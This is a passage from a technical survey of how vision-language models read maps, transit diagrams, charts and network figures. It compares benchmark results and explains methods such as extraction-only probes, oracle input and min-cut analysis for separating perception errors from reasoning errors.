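But o3 doesn't fit this pattern. It located only 34% of the markers, so it would locate both markers in about 12% of cases, yet it found the exact shortest route 34% of the time. One likely reason is that directions need only the road the driver takes from the marker, while the marker task requires the names of both crossing roads. The lower tasks clearly matter, but their scores don't strictly limit the route score.

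The researchers also examined a sample of o3's wrong routes. The most common error, at 26%, was a turn from one road onto another that doesn't meet it. Other routes began or ended on the wrong road (22%), turned the wrong way (18%), contained a slightly wrong road name (17%) or continued past the destination (15%). A route with an invented connection can look sensible because all its roads may be real and close together. To find out that it can't be driven, someone has to trace it on the map or use a program to check it against the street graph.

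Routes were also harder to find when they were longer and when the map showed a larger area. o3 found the shortest route on 51% of the most detailed maps but only 24% of those showing the largest area.

### Choosing by road distance

Venkatanarayanan and Isaac tested seven models, most of them newer, on maps of ten American city centres. The model sees a street map with numbered markers and answers by naming one or more markers, and a program checks the answer against the street graph. The table shows percentage scores for seven of the 12 tasks. The last column gives the range for five smaller models.

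| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the place on the correct side of a marked zone | 100 | 100 | 79–100 |
| Give a legal route through a required point | 98 | 98 | 70–98 |
| Give a route without stairs | 74 | 70 | 30–73 |
| Give a route around a closed road | 56 | 57 | 35–63 |
| Go to the nearest place of one type by way of another | 71 | 51 | 8–39 |
| Pick the depot that reaches the most customers | 47 | 45 | 19–35 |
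| Pick the pin with the shortest total road distance | 20 | 17 | 17–21 |

The 98% for legal routes is weaker evidence of line-following than it seems. A model gives its route as a list of markers, and the program fills in the streets between them, so the model can't invent a connection. A route naming only the start, the required point and the destination would apparently also count as legal, even if the model hadn't traced any streets. Scores are much lower in the task with a closed road, where the model has to choose markers that lead around the obstacle.

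In the last task, the model must find the pin p that minimises the sum of the road distances to several delivery points:

total(p) = d(p, D₁) + d(p, D₂) + … + d(p, Dₙ)

All seven models scored at about the level of random guessing. The researchers had removed every case in which the pin that looks closest on the image is also the best by road, so picking the closest-looking pin is always wrong. They conclude that the models fail at comparing road distances, not at seeing the map. This is plausible because the models read the markers well, but the study doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't give the models the street graph as text, so some of the failures could come from misreading the streets.

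The models' answers also depended on the zoom level. Each question came with two maps, one about a kilometre across and one about 350 metres across, and both showed all the markers the question required. Even the most consistent model gave matching answers for the two maps only about 73% of the time.

### Transit maps

Metro maps simplify geography but add lines that share tracks, hundreds of station names, and transfers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonMap*, wrote 1,008 questions about the transit maps of 30 cities. A program accepts a route only if it passes all of these checks:

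- it begins and ends at the right stations
- every line it uses exists
- each line stops at the stations where the passenger gets on and off
- the passenger boards each new line at the station where the previous one dropped them off

The last check is for missed transfers. "Take the Red Line to Museum, then the Blue Line from City Hall" fails even if both lines are real, because the passenger has no way to get from Museum to City Hall. The best open model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, gave a correct route for 27% of the short questions and 24% of the long ones, which also ask about the stops along the way.

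The size of these maps is itself an obstacle. They average 5,839 × 5,449 pixels, so scaling a typical one down to the 2,576-pixel limit of recent Claude models would shrink a station name from 20 pixels tall to less than 9.

*MapTab* (Shang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on metro maps from 160 cities and simpler maps of 168 tourist attractions. In one test, the model plans a route from the map alone. In the other, it also receives a table of the stations or sights with values such as travel time and price, and must find the best route by those criteria. The table below shows the percentage of exactly correct routes.

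| Participant | Metro: map only | Metro: map and table | Tourist: map only | Tourist: map and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.1 | 62.2 | 91.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.2 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 43.6 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 11.6 | 14.8 | 42.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 12.1 |

The version with the table is harder because it requires weighing several criteria, and people did much worse on it. But on metro maps, all four models did better with the table. The table lists the station names as text, so reading them from the crowded image was probably a major obstacle. On the simpler tourist maps, which the models had less trouble reading, the extra criteria lowered their scores, as they did for people. The human participants were the paper's authors, who worked on a sample of the tasks, so their scores are only a rough guide.

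Many wrong routes were correct at the start. Shang and colleagues also measured how much of each route was correct before the first mistake, and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 65% on metro maps without the table. That average includes the 44% of routes that were entirely correct, so the first mistake in its wrong routes came, on average, a little over a third of the way along.

### Reading the map or remembering the place

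A model could give a correct route on the London Underground without looking at the map, because its training data may include thousands of descriptions of the network. To test this, Feng and colleagues asked the same questions without the image. Most models did noticeably worse, though some answers were still correct. Memory therefore explains part of the scores on real transit maps, but not all. *MapTab* also uses real metro networks, so its map-only scores may include some remembered routes.

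*OmniMapBench* (2026) proposes a Visual Dependency Index, which measures how much a benchmark's scores depend on the image. Other researchers tried to design questions that models couldn't answer from memory. Pyo and colleagues discarded questions that could be answered without the map, and *CartoMapQA* and *MapReason-OSM* use markers at places that guidebooks don't mention.

Maps of imaginary places offer another control, because models cannot have memorized them. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) includes a small test with 32 hand-drawn maps of landmarks such as a picket fence. Qwen3-VL models listed the landmark names with an F1 of 88 to 90, and Gemma 3 models scored 81 to 82. On one map with 14 landmarks, the Qwen models placed all of them correctly or nearly so, while at least one Gemma model was clearly wrong about six. These models can evidently read names and rough positions from such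 maps, although listing landmarks is much easier than planning a route.

Changing the names on a real map would test more directly whether a model reads it. If the names of two stations on a metro map were swapped, a model that read the map would give the new route, and one that relied on memory would give the old one. Removing the image shows only whether a model can answer from memory, not whether it relies on memory when it has the map.

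### Training on invented maps and mazes

In *MapTrace*, Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues (2025) trained models to trace routes on invented maps of places such as zoos and shopping malls. An image generator drew about 4,000 maps, a program found the walkable areas by colour and computed shortest paths, and language models filtered out bad examples. This produced 23,000 paths. People who checked a sample of 200 rated 18% as low quality.

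The researchers then tested the models on 96 real maps from an older benchmark, MapBench. Each model had to give the coordinates of points along the route, and the score measured how far its path was from one drawn by a person. Training reduced this distance from 1.29 to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which improved on all nine types of map. Gemma 3 27B improved less, from 1.29 to 1.13, and did worse after training on maps of malls, campuses and urban areas.

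The paper also reports that Gemma's "success rate" rose from 88.3% to 94.7%. But a path counts as a success if the program can read its coordinates and compute a distance, even if the path goes through a building. The distances are better evidence that the models learned to follow paths, though they don't show how many routes a visitor could walk.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (Shen, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Ariadne, a training method that uses mazes instead of maps and is unrelated to *Knossos and Ariadne*. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 4,700 mazes with solutions of up to five steps. Before training, the model failed every five-step maze in 1,024 attempts each. After training, it solved 7.6% of them on the first attempt and all of them within 128 attempts. It also solved some mazes with six or seven steps, but none with eight.

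Some of this improvement carried over to real maps. On MapBench, a score of 1 means the shortest possible route, and higher scores are worse. The model improved from 2.29 to 1.47 on trail maps and from 1.86 to 1.48 on national park maps, but hardly at all on mall maps (1.43 to 1.41) and urban maps (1.93 to 1.91).

On *ReasonMap*'s transit maps, accuracy rose only from 13.3% to 14.5% on short questions and from 6.0% to 7.5% on long ones. The test set has 312 questions, so the gain on long questions is about five more correct answers. Mazes have no station names, coloured lines or transfers, so practice with them can teach a model to search for a path but not to read a transit network. Shen and colleagues found similarly small gains on transit maps with the newer Qwen3-VL 8B.

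## How extraction-only probes separate perception errors from reasoning errors

Testers can use an extraction-only probe to find out whether a VLM's wrong answer comes from a perception error or a reasoning error. In a separate request, they ask the model to write out the information the task needs from the figure without solving the problem. A wrong transcription suggests a perception error, and a correct one suggests that the mistake came later. Neither result is proof, because the model reads the figure again for the probe and may read it differently.

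### Three requests per question

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The tester fixes the reference task state and its format. For the sum of two bars, it might be the pair (37, 52).
2. The model receives the figure and transcribes the task state.
3. The model receives the correct task state as text, without the figure, and solves the problem. This text is called oracle input. A wrong answer here can't come from misreading the figure.
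4. The model receives the figure and the original question. Its reply is the direct answer.
5. The tester records the three results side by side for each question and counts the combinations.

The table lists every combination except three correct results.

| Transcription | Answer from oracle input | Direct answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Perception error |
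| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both, so better reading alone would probably not help |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Composition failure: the model can do each step separately but not both together |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Luck, or reasoning that varies between attempts |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Right | Luck, errors that cancel out, or a better reading in the direct request |

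Average scores can't replace this count. Suppose a model transcribes 80 of 100 figures correctly and answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly. If it answered all 20 misread questions wrongly, half of its 40 wrong answers came with a misreading. If it happened to answer all 20 correctly, none did. The averages are the same in both cases. In general, with N questions, R misreadings and A wrong answers, the number of questions that have both is somewhere between

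max(0, R + A − N) and min(R, A)

Adding the average accuracy on oracle input still leaves the number of composition failures uncertain. If the model in this example also solves 80 of the 100 problems from oracle input, that number could be anything from 0 to 40.

### Mathematics problems shown as images

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, ran part of this procedure on 500 mathematics problems, each shown as an image of black text on a white background. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out the text and, in a separate request, to solve the problem from the image. These results are from the model before the researchers trained it with TIGER, a method they developed.

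| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read correctly | 351 | 133 | 484 |
| Text misread | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 356 | 144 | 500 |

Of the 144 problems the model answered wrongly, it had read 133 (92%) correctly. Misreading a problem made a wrong answer more likely (69%, compared with 27% when the model read the problem correctly), but the model misread too few problems for this to explain many of the errors.

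Only 16 problems were misread, so at most 16 of the 144 errors could involve a misreading. In this case, the averages alone would almost have been enough to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Misreadings are much more common in charts and graph drawings, so it is much harder to tell from the averages there how many errors involve one.

The table has no column for oracle input, so it doesn't show how many of the 133 problems the model could have solved from text. In a related comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B solved an average of 75.5% of the problems from the original text and 70.9% from the images over three runs. That means it failed about 122 of the 500 problems from text and only about 23 more from images. Most of the 133 errors therefore probably come from mathematics that is too hard for the model in any form.

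Lau and colleagues also had the model work from its own transcriptions, and it solved 76.4% of the problems. It had evidently read the problems well enough, so the extra errors arose when it worked directly from the image. These images contain only text, so they are weak evidence about figures in which a model has to measure heights or follow lines.

### Optimization problems with their data in figures

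Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an extraction-only probe on figures from *MM-OptBench*, their benchmark of 780 optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods or the shortest schedule for a set of machines. The text of each problem gives the goal and the rules, while most of the data are in network drawings, maps, tables or timelines. There are 26 types of problem, with 10 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard problems of each type.

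The model has to write a mathematical formulation and a Python program that solves it. The researchers run the program and compare its result with the optimal value, found beforehand by an exact solver. They produced the figures, reference data and correct answer for each problem from a single record, so the figures and reference data are unlikely to disagree.

Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose VLMs from 2025 and early 2026. On average over five runs, GPT-5.4 solved 52.1% of the problems on a single attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51.3%, while the other four solved less than a quarter. About 92% of the programs from the two leading models ran without crashing, so most of their failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong result.

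For each failure in one typical run, the researchers asked the model to extract the data from the same text and figures. In a separate test, they gave the models the correct data for all 780 problems as text.

| Model | Solved from figures | Solved from correct data | Failures from figures | Extraction wrong | Extraction right | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 74.2% | 366 | 82.0% | 15.8% | 2.2% |
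| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 69.1% | 378 | 64.8% | 26.7% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8% | 67.7% | 594 | 75.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1% | 42.8% | 639 | 53.7% | 42.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.5% | 31.3% | 651 | 51.9% | 44.2% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.6% | 25.3% | 674 | 55.3% | 39.2% | 5.5% |
| All six | 29.4% | 51.7% | 3,302 | 62.1% | 32.7% | 5.2% |

The last three columns give shares of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved less than half as many problems as Gemini from the figures but almost as many from the correct data, so most of the gap between them comes from errors in reading the figures. GLM-4.5V solved a quarter of the problems even with the correct data.

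The extraction was wrong in 2,049 cases, or 62% of the failures, but correct data raised the number of solved cases by only 1,043, or about a third of the failures. Misreading therefore can't be assumed to have caused all 62%. In many of the cases where a model misread the figure, it would apparently also have written a wrong program from the right numbers. The paper reports totals for each test but not each case's results on both, so the size of this overlap is uncertain.

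With the correct data, the models still failed in 2,259 cases. In 59% of these, they formulated the problem wrongly or used an inadequate method. In 30%, the program crashed or ran out of time, and in the rest the reply contained no usable program.

Li and colleagues also tested three small models trained for mathematical reasoning. The models solved none of the 780 problems, and only one between them when given the correct data. Testing how well such models read the figures explains little about their failures, because they can't write a working program.

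### One shipping problem

One type of problem in *MM-OptBench* is minimum-cost flow. The figure shows a network in which each node has a number for its supply (positive) or demand (negative), and each arrow has a capacity and a cost per unit. The text explains these labels but gives none of the numbers. The correct formulation is

minimise Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ − Σⱼ xⱼᵢ = bᵢ for every node i, and 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ for every arrow

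where xᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from i to j, cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit, uᵢⱼ is the capacity, and bᵢ is the supply or demand at node i. The task state consists of the arrows and all the values of b, u and c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that node A supplies 5 units and node D needs 5. The arrows have these labels:

| Arrow | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 4 | 2 |
| B→D | 4 | 1 |
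| A→C | 5 | 3 |
| C→D | 5 | 2 |

The cheapest plan sends 4 units through B at a cost of 3 each and 1 unit through C at a cost of 5, for a total cost of 17.

In the scored request, the model receives the text and the figure. It must list its assumptions, write the formulation, and write a program that contains all the data. If it misreads the capacity of A→B as 1, its program sends 1 unit through B and 4 through C and returns 23. The program runs without an error, so its output doesn't reveal the misreading.

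The extraction request uses the same text and figure but tells the model not to solve the problem or write any code. The model must return the data as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and list anything it is unsure about. The researchers record a wrong extraction if the model reports the capacity as 1 again, and a correct one if it now reports 4, even though the failed program contains a 1.

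In the oracle-input test, the prompt includes the reference data and an instruction to use them instead of reading values from the figure. If the program now returns 17, the model can solve the problem when given the right numbers.

The real networks range from 6 nodes and 7 arrows to 20 nodes and 52 arrows. The smallest have 20 numbers to read, and the largest have 124. If a model read each number with 98% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would read every number correctly in about 67% of the smallest networks and 8% of the largest.

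Across all five types of network problem, GPT-5.4 solved 38.7% from the figures and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.7%. When given the correct data, GPT-5.4 solved 88.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86.7%. GPT-5.4's disadvantage on these problems therefore seems to come almost entirely from misreading the figures.

### What a probe can prove

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct extraction shows that the model can read the figure, but not that it did so when it answered. The request can also affect how well a model reads. In Liu's grid tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash seemed to read drawings less accurately when it had to write a program in the same request.

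The best remedy in *MM-OptBench* would be to check the data in the failed program, since the prompt already requires the model to include them there. Liu used a similar method to tell good programs based on misread graphs from bad programs based on correctly read ones. If the direct answer contains no data, a tester can calculate an answer from the model's extraction and compare it with the direct answer. If a model wrongly gives 83 as the sum of two bars and extracts them as 31 and 52, it probably misread them the same way both times. Asking for several extractions also helps, because an error that appears in all of them is more likely to have affected the direct answer.

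A wrong or incomplete extraction doesn't prove that the model failed to see something. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B geometry problems in three forms and let it reason step by step. It solved 75.9% from text written by people, 72.5% from the image, and 60.3% from its own description of the image. They told it to describe every number and label, but its descriptions must often have lacked something it could use when it had the image. A fixed list of items to transcribe would make such omissions less likely.

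Li and colleagues ran the extraction probe only after failures, so there is no base rate. If GPT-5.4's extractions were also wrong for half of the problems it solved, the 82% figure for its failures would mean much less. Harder problems also contain more data to misread, so misreadings and failures would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. Testers should therefore compare extractions for solved and failed problems, and compare problems of similar difficulty. Lau and colleagues' table allows the first comparison, with misreadings in 7.6% of wrong answers and 1.4% of right ones.

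Formatting errors can also look like misreadings. Li and colleagues handle the most obvious ones by marking a reply as unresolved if their program can't parse it. Of the 174 unresolved cases, 104 were such replies, mostly incomplete or malformed JSON, and 70 were requests that the researchers didn't run or that broke off. Even if all 174 were misreadings, the share of wrong extractions would rise only from 62.1% to 67.3%.

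Valid JSON in an unexpected layout is a bigger concern. The published prompt template names the outer fields but doesn't specify how to arrange the data inside them. One model might list an arrow as "A→B", while another uses separate fields for its start and end. The paper doesn't explain how the scoring program matches such variants to the reference. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the model an empty form to fill in. The tester can also run the scoring program on correct data in several layouts to check that it accepts all of them.

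Strict matching can also lead the tester to attribute a failure to a misreading that didn't cause it. If a model reads the capacity of C→D in the shipping example as 6 instead of 5, the lowest cost is still 17, because only one unit takes that route. If the program then fails because it reverses the signs of supply and demand, an exact comparison would still record the misreading, and the failure would look like a perception error. Scoring each item separately shows how much the model misread, and leaving out items that the question doesn't require removes some of the irrelevant errors. To find out whether the remaining errors matter, the tester can solve the problem with the misread values and see if the answer changes.

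Oracle input can make a model's reasoning easier as well as its reading. The reference data in *MM-OptBench* may include relations that follow from the figure, such as which customers lie within reach of which warehouse. A model given these pairs doesn't have to work them out from coordinates, so part of the increase from 29.4% to 51.7% may come from easier calculation. To isolate reading errors, the oracle text should contain only what a person could read off the figure, in about the same form.

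Small print doesn't seem to explain many of the misreadings. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 80% of their width and height and tested the three weakest of the six models again. Average accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 16.1% at full size. It didn't fall clearly until the images were shrunk to 40% of their original size, when it dropped to 11.0%.

### Asking for boxes instead of numbers

A count is especially hard to check with a transcription, because a model can supply the usual number from memory. If it says that a five-legged pig has four legs, it will probably write "4" in the transcription too, and the mistake will look like a perception error. Ding and colleagues instead asked models to draw a box around each leg, which requires a location for every leg counted.

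Two open models answered 332 counting questions about Vo and colleagues' altered images, and also answered from a sentence that stated the correct count. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome when the models received low-resolution images and answered without reasoning first.

| Boxes | Direct answer | Ding and colleagues' label | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
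| Right number | Right | Genuine | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong number | Right | Right without seeing | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Right number | Wrong | Seen, not used | 26.5 | 3.6 |
| Wrong number | Wrong | See error | 69.3 | 88.6 |

The scheme's fifth label, "think error", applies when a model draws the right boxes but answers wrongly even when working from the text. Neither model made this error, which is to be expected because the text contains the answer.

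Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes for about 29% of the questions but answered only 7% of those correctly. In the other 93% of those, it could locate the parts but still gave a wrong count. Most of its wrong answers came with wrong boxes, so it often misread the image too.

When the number of boxes differed between an original image and its altered version, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer changed only 10.9% of the time. This rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The question is the same for both images, so a model that relies only on the usual number will give the same answer for both.

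Replacing the image with a plain grey picture changed 94.6% of the answers. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the familiar count 75.9% of the time with the original image, but only 16.6% with the grey one. A picture of a pig apparently prompts the model to recall the usual number of legs, and the grey picture doesn't, so the changed answers don't show that the model counted the legs in the image.

Giving Qwen3-VL-8B its own bounding boxes before it answered raised its accuracy at high resolution from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL3.5-8B's boxes were usually wrong, and giving it those boxes lowered its accuracy from 10.5% to 7.2%.

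Boxes also have weaknesses. For counting questions, Ding and colleagues check only the number of boxes, so a model could get credit for boxes in the wrong places. Boxes can also reflect expectation rather than what is in the image. Another dataset contains photographs from which an object was removed, and models sometimes drew a box where the object used to be. In the cases where Qwen3-VL-8B did this, it correctly answered that the object was gone 46.7% of the time when answering directly, but never when given its boxes first.

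A model may also see an object without being able to point to it precisely. On questions about small objects in large photographs, InternVL3.5-8B put its box in the right place 0.5% of the time but answered 52.9% correctly. It got 35.1% right without the image, so some of those answers were guesses, but its box accuracy still clearly understates what it can see. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar problem when it had to count dots by tagging them.

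For charts and networks, bounding boxes can show whether the model has found the right bar or number, but the tester still needs a transcription to see what value it read or which nodes it identified as an arrow's endpoints.

### Labels from a judge

Researchers can also read a model's wrong answers and label each error, or have another model do it. This requires no extra requests to the tested model and examines the failed reply itself. But the labels can be based only on what the tested model wrote. If the reply gives a wrong total without intermediate values, it may be impossible to tell a misread number from an addition mistake.

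*WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly. The researchers sorted the errors of several models into four types: finding the wrong part of the table, misreading its contents, faulty reasoning and misunderstanding. The first two types, which this report counts as perception errors, made up most of the errors for nearly all of these models.

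The paper doesn't report whether people or a model assigned the labels, or how often two judges agreed. Its figure of about 96% agreement between people and GPT-5.2 is for whether answers were correct, which is much easier to judge than why an answer is wrong. Judges also need clear definitions, because Sun and colleagues counted some errors on altered graph images as visual reasoning errors, while this report counts them as perception errors.

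A separate test in *WildTableBench* supports the finding that models often read from the wrong place. Huang and colleagues asked models for the contents of single cells in 50 spreadsheet images, 2,489 times in all. A program checked the answers, so the result doesn't rely on a judge. Accuracy generally fell towards the bottom right of the table, even for the strongest models.

Oracle input would be a good way to check the judge's labels. If a wrong answer is labeled as due only to a misread cell, the model should usually answer correctly when given the correct cells as text.

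*MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares two vision encoders connected to the same language model on questions about financial tables. One encoder was for general images, and the other had additional training on documents and tables. Accuracy was 57.8% with the general encoder and 72.2% with the document encoder. When the researchers supplied the facts needed for each answer as text, the scores were 79.8% and 79.6%. The difference between the encoders therefore came from extracting the facts from the image. Supplying only the relevant facts also saves the model from choosing them, so the test doesn't separate misreading a cell from picking the wrong one.

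Jiang and colleagues then trained a model to show its evidence in the same reply as its answer. The model cites each cell it uses by row, column and value, and then writes out the calculation. A program scores the cited cells with F1 and counts a cell as correct only if all three parts match. This avoids the second request and the judge, although the model could still cite cells it didn't use.

The program scores the calculation by comparing its result with the reference, so a misread cell usually makes a sound calculation count as wrong too. A better diagnostic would check whether the model chose the right operation and carried it out correctly on the values it cited.

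## How a misread value changes the final answer

A misread value can double the answer, shift it slightly or leave it correct, depending on what the model has to calculate. Small errors usually matter little when the model adds the values of two bars, but when it subtracts one from the other, the errors can be larger than the difference. In a flow network, misreading a pipe's capacity may change the answer or have no effect, depending on the pipe.

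### Which capacities matter in a network

*GOBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with four arrows as an example. The capacities are 5 for A→B, 4 for A→C, 3 for B→D and 6 for C→D, and the question is how much can flow from A to D. At most 3 units can go through B, because B→D is limited to 3, and at most 4 can go through C, because A→C is limited to 4, so the answer is 7.

The table shows what a model would get if it misread the network and then calculated correctly.

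| What the model reads | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 7 |
| B→D as 8 | 9 |
| No arrow from C to D | 3 |
| A→B as 6 | 7 |
| B→D as 4 and A→C as 3 | 7 |

The first misreading is off by 5 but raises the answer by only 2, because A→B can still carry at most 5 units. In the last row, the answer is right even though two facts are wrong.

A minimum cut explains these results. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, one containing A and the other containing D. Its capacity is the total capacity of the arrows from A's group to D's group. All flow from A to D must cross every cut, so it can't exceed any cut's capacity. According to the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut.

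| Nodes in A's group | Arrows that cross | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→B, A→C | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| A, B | A→C, B→D | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A, C | A→B, C→D | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| A, B, C | B→D, C→D | 3 + 6 = 9 |

If a model misreads one capacity as c and everything else is right, it gets

flow = min(p, q + c)

where p is the smallest cut that the arrow doesn't cross, and q is what the other arrows contribute to the smallest cut that it does cross. For B→D this is min(9, 4 + c), so any misreading changes the answer, but never to more than 9. For A→B it is min(7, 4 + c). A model could read this capacity as 3 or as 50 and still get 7.

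A→C and B→D form the minimum cut, so errors in these two capacities matter most. The errors cancel out if one capacity is read too high and the other too low by the same amount. A→B and C→D have capacity to spare, so misreading either one affects the answer only if the reading is much too low.

The same rule applies to arrows that the model invents. An extra arrow from B to C with a capacity of 2 crosses the minimum cut and raises the answer to 9, but an extra arrow from C to B does not change the answer.

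A model can get the total flow right and still give a plan that won't work. If it reads B→D as 4 and A→C as 3, it will send 4 units along B→D, which can carry only 3. Asking the model for the flow along each arrow would reveal the mistake.

### Sums, differences and yes-or-no questions

Suppose two bars have values of 54 and 50, and a model reads them as 56.5 and 47.6. Both readings are within 5%, so relaxed accuracy would accept either one as an answer. But the difference between them is 8.9, more than twice the true difference of 4. The table also includes readings of 51.5 and 52, which are within 5% too but reverse the order of the bars.

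| Question | True answer | Read as 56.5 and 47.6 | Read as 51.5 and 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do A and B add up to? | 104 | 104.1 | 103.5 |
| How much larger is A than B? | 4 | 8.9 | −0.5 |
| By what percentage does A exceed B? | 8% | 18.7% | −1.0% |
| Which is larger? | A | A | B |
| Are both above 45? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each reading of two positive values a and b can be off by a share ε, their sum is off by at most the same share. The relative error of the difference can be as large as

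ε × (a + b) / |a − b|

If a model misreads each bar by up to 5%, the error in the difference between bars of 54 and 50 can reach 130% of the true difference. For bars of 90 and 10, it can reach only about 6%. Questions about small changes between large values, such as year-to-year growth, are therefore the most sensitive to imprecise reading.

These limits assume the worst combination of errors. If a model reads both bars 3 units too high, it gets 57 and 53. The difference is still 4, but the sum is 110, too high to pass the 5% rule. Errors in the same direction are common in some figures. *Seeing Without Understanding* (2026) tested models on board games such as chess and found that they often misplaced neighbouring pieces in the same direction. A model that does this may still correctly identify which pieces are next to each other while getting their squares wrong.

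A ranking changes only if the errors are larger than the gap between two values. Yes-or-no answers are even less sensitive to reading errors, and a guess is right half the time. In the four-arrow network, a model that misses C→D and misreads every other capacity will still correctly say that something can flow from A to D. But if a network has only one route, missing any arrow on it changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

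### Passing every check with the wrong flow

GOBench tests maximum-flow problems on networks with 5 to 20 nodes. The text of each problem lists every arrow and its capacity. In one version the model also gets a drawing of the same network, which adds no information. The model has to return four things, and a program checks each of them:

1. a numbered list of the nodes
2. the network, written out in a fixed format
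3. a program that a solver can run
4. a proposed flow

The table gives the percentage of the 100 test problems for which the solution passed each check when models had both the text and the drawing. The last column shows the average gap between the flow and the optimum for the solutions that passed.

| Model | Nodes | Network | Program | Solution | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8% |
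| GPT-5 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 88 | 90 | 89 | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 92 | 34 | 23 | 15 | 281% |

Misreading the arrows in the drawing can't fully explain Qwen3-VL-4B's fall from 92% to 34%, because the text also lists them and the model did even worse with the text alone (12%, 8%, 6% and 4%). Some replies were probably too long. In a version of the model that Chen and colleagues trained, 56% of replies reached the length limit with the drawing, compared with 14% without it, and a reply that is cut off usually fails the checks. Among the trained model's other replies, 93% passed the network check with the drawing and 86% without it, but 75% contained a working program with the drawing, compared with 86% without it.

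The network check tests only whether the model wrote a network in a valid and consistent form. It doesn't compare the arrows and capacities with the true ones, so a model passes even if it misreads the capacity of B→D as 8. The last check is meant to test whether the flow is feasible, not whether it is the largest possible. Sending 3 units through B and none through C is feasible in the four-arrow network, but the maximum is 7.

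Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check on every problem, but its flows were off by 77% on average, although a few very large errors probably account for much of that. With the text alone, its flows were off by 58% on average. Since the text contains all the capacities, many of these errors probably come from miscalculating the flow.

Even the feasibility check seems to have been too lenient. A flow that the true network can carry is never larger than the maximum, so its gap from the maximum can't be more than 100%. Qwen3-VL-4B's average gap was 281%, so some of the solutions that passed couldn't have worked on the true network.

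Chen and colleagues point out that a single error in the network can break several rules at once. Suppose a model thinks that the arrow from B leads to C instead of D. The best flow in its network is 6, which includes 2 units from B to C. That arrow doesn't exist in the real network, so 2 units are left at B, and C sends out 2 more units than it receives.

### From network diagrams to code

In *Vision Language Models for Optimization-Driven Intent Processing in Autonomous Networks*, Ahmed, Zhu and Choudhury (2026) gave four models 85 network management problems, such as routing traffic at the lowest cost. Each problem has two versions. One shows the numbers only in a diagram, so the model has to read it, and the other lists them all in the text. The model writes a program, and its answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the optimum.

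| Model | Program runs: text | Program runs: diagram | Right answer: text | Right answer: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 93% | 72% | 86% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 62% | 66% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 62% | 67% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16% | 18% | 2% | 1% |

Of the programs GPT-5-Mini wrote that ran, 38% gave a wrong answer when it worked from diagrams, compared with 8% when it worked from text. The overall pattern resembles that in *MM-OptBench*, where correct data raised the average share of solved problems from 29% to 52%.

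Ahmed and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42% to reading errors: misread capacities (18%), wrong node labels (12%) and missed edges (12%). Another 31% had wrong or missing constraints, 18% were programming errors, and 9% had the wrong goal, such as maximising a cost. These shares are approximate, since 31% of 50 isn't a whole number.

Maximum flow was one of the harder types of problem. GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved only one of the five problems, although the networks had at most five nodes. GPT-5-Mini and Claude solved all five travelling-salesman problems, which had up to ten nodes, so the number of nodes can't explain the difference. To solve a flow problem, a model must read arrow directions and capacities, but it must also include constraints that the models often left out, so misreading is only one possible cause of the wrong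 answers.

### How many failures a correct description fixes

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) used a form of oracle input for physics and geometry problems, replacing each image with a human-written caption. Of the problems each model got wrong from the image, the table shows the percentage it got right from the caption.

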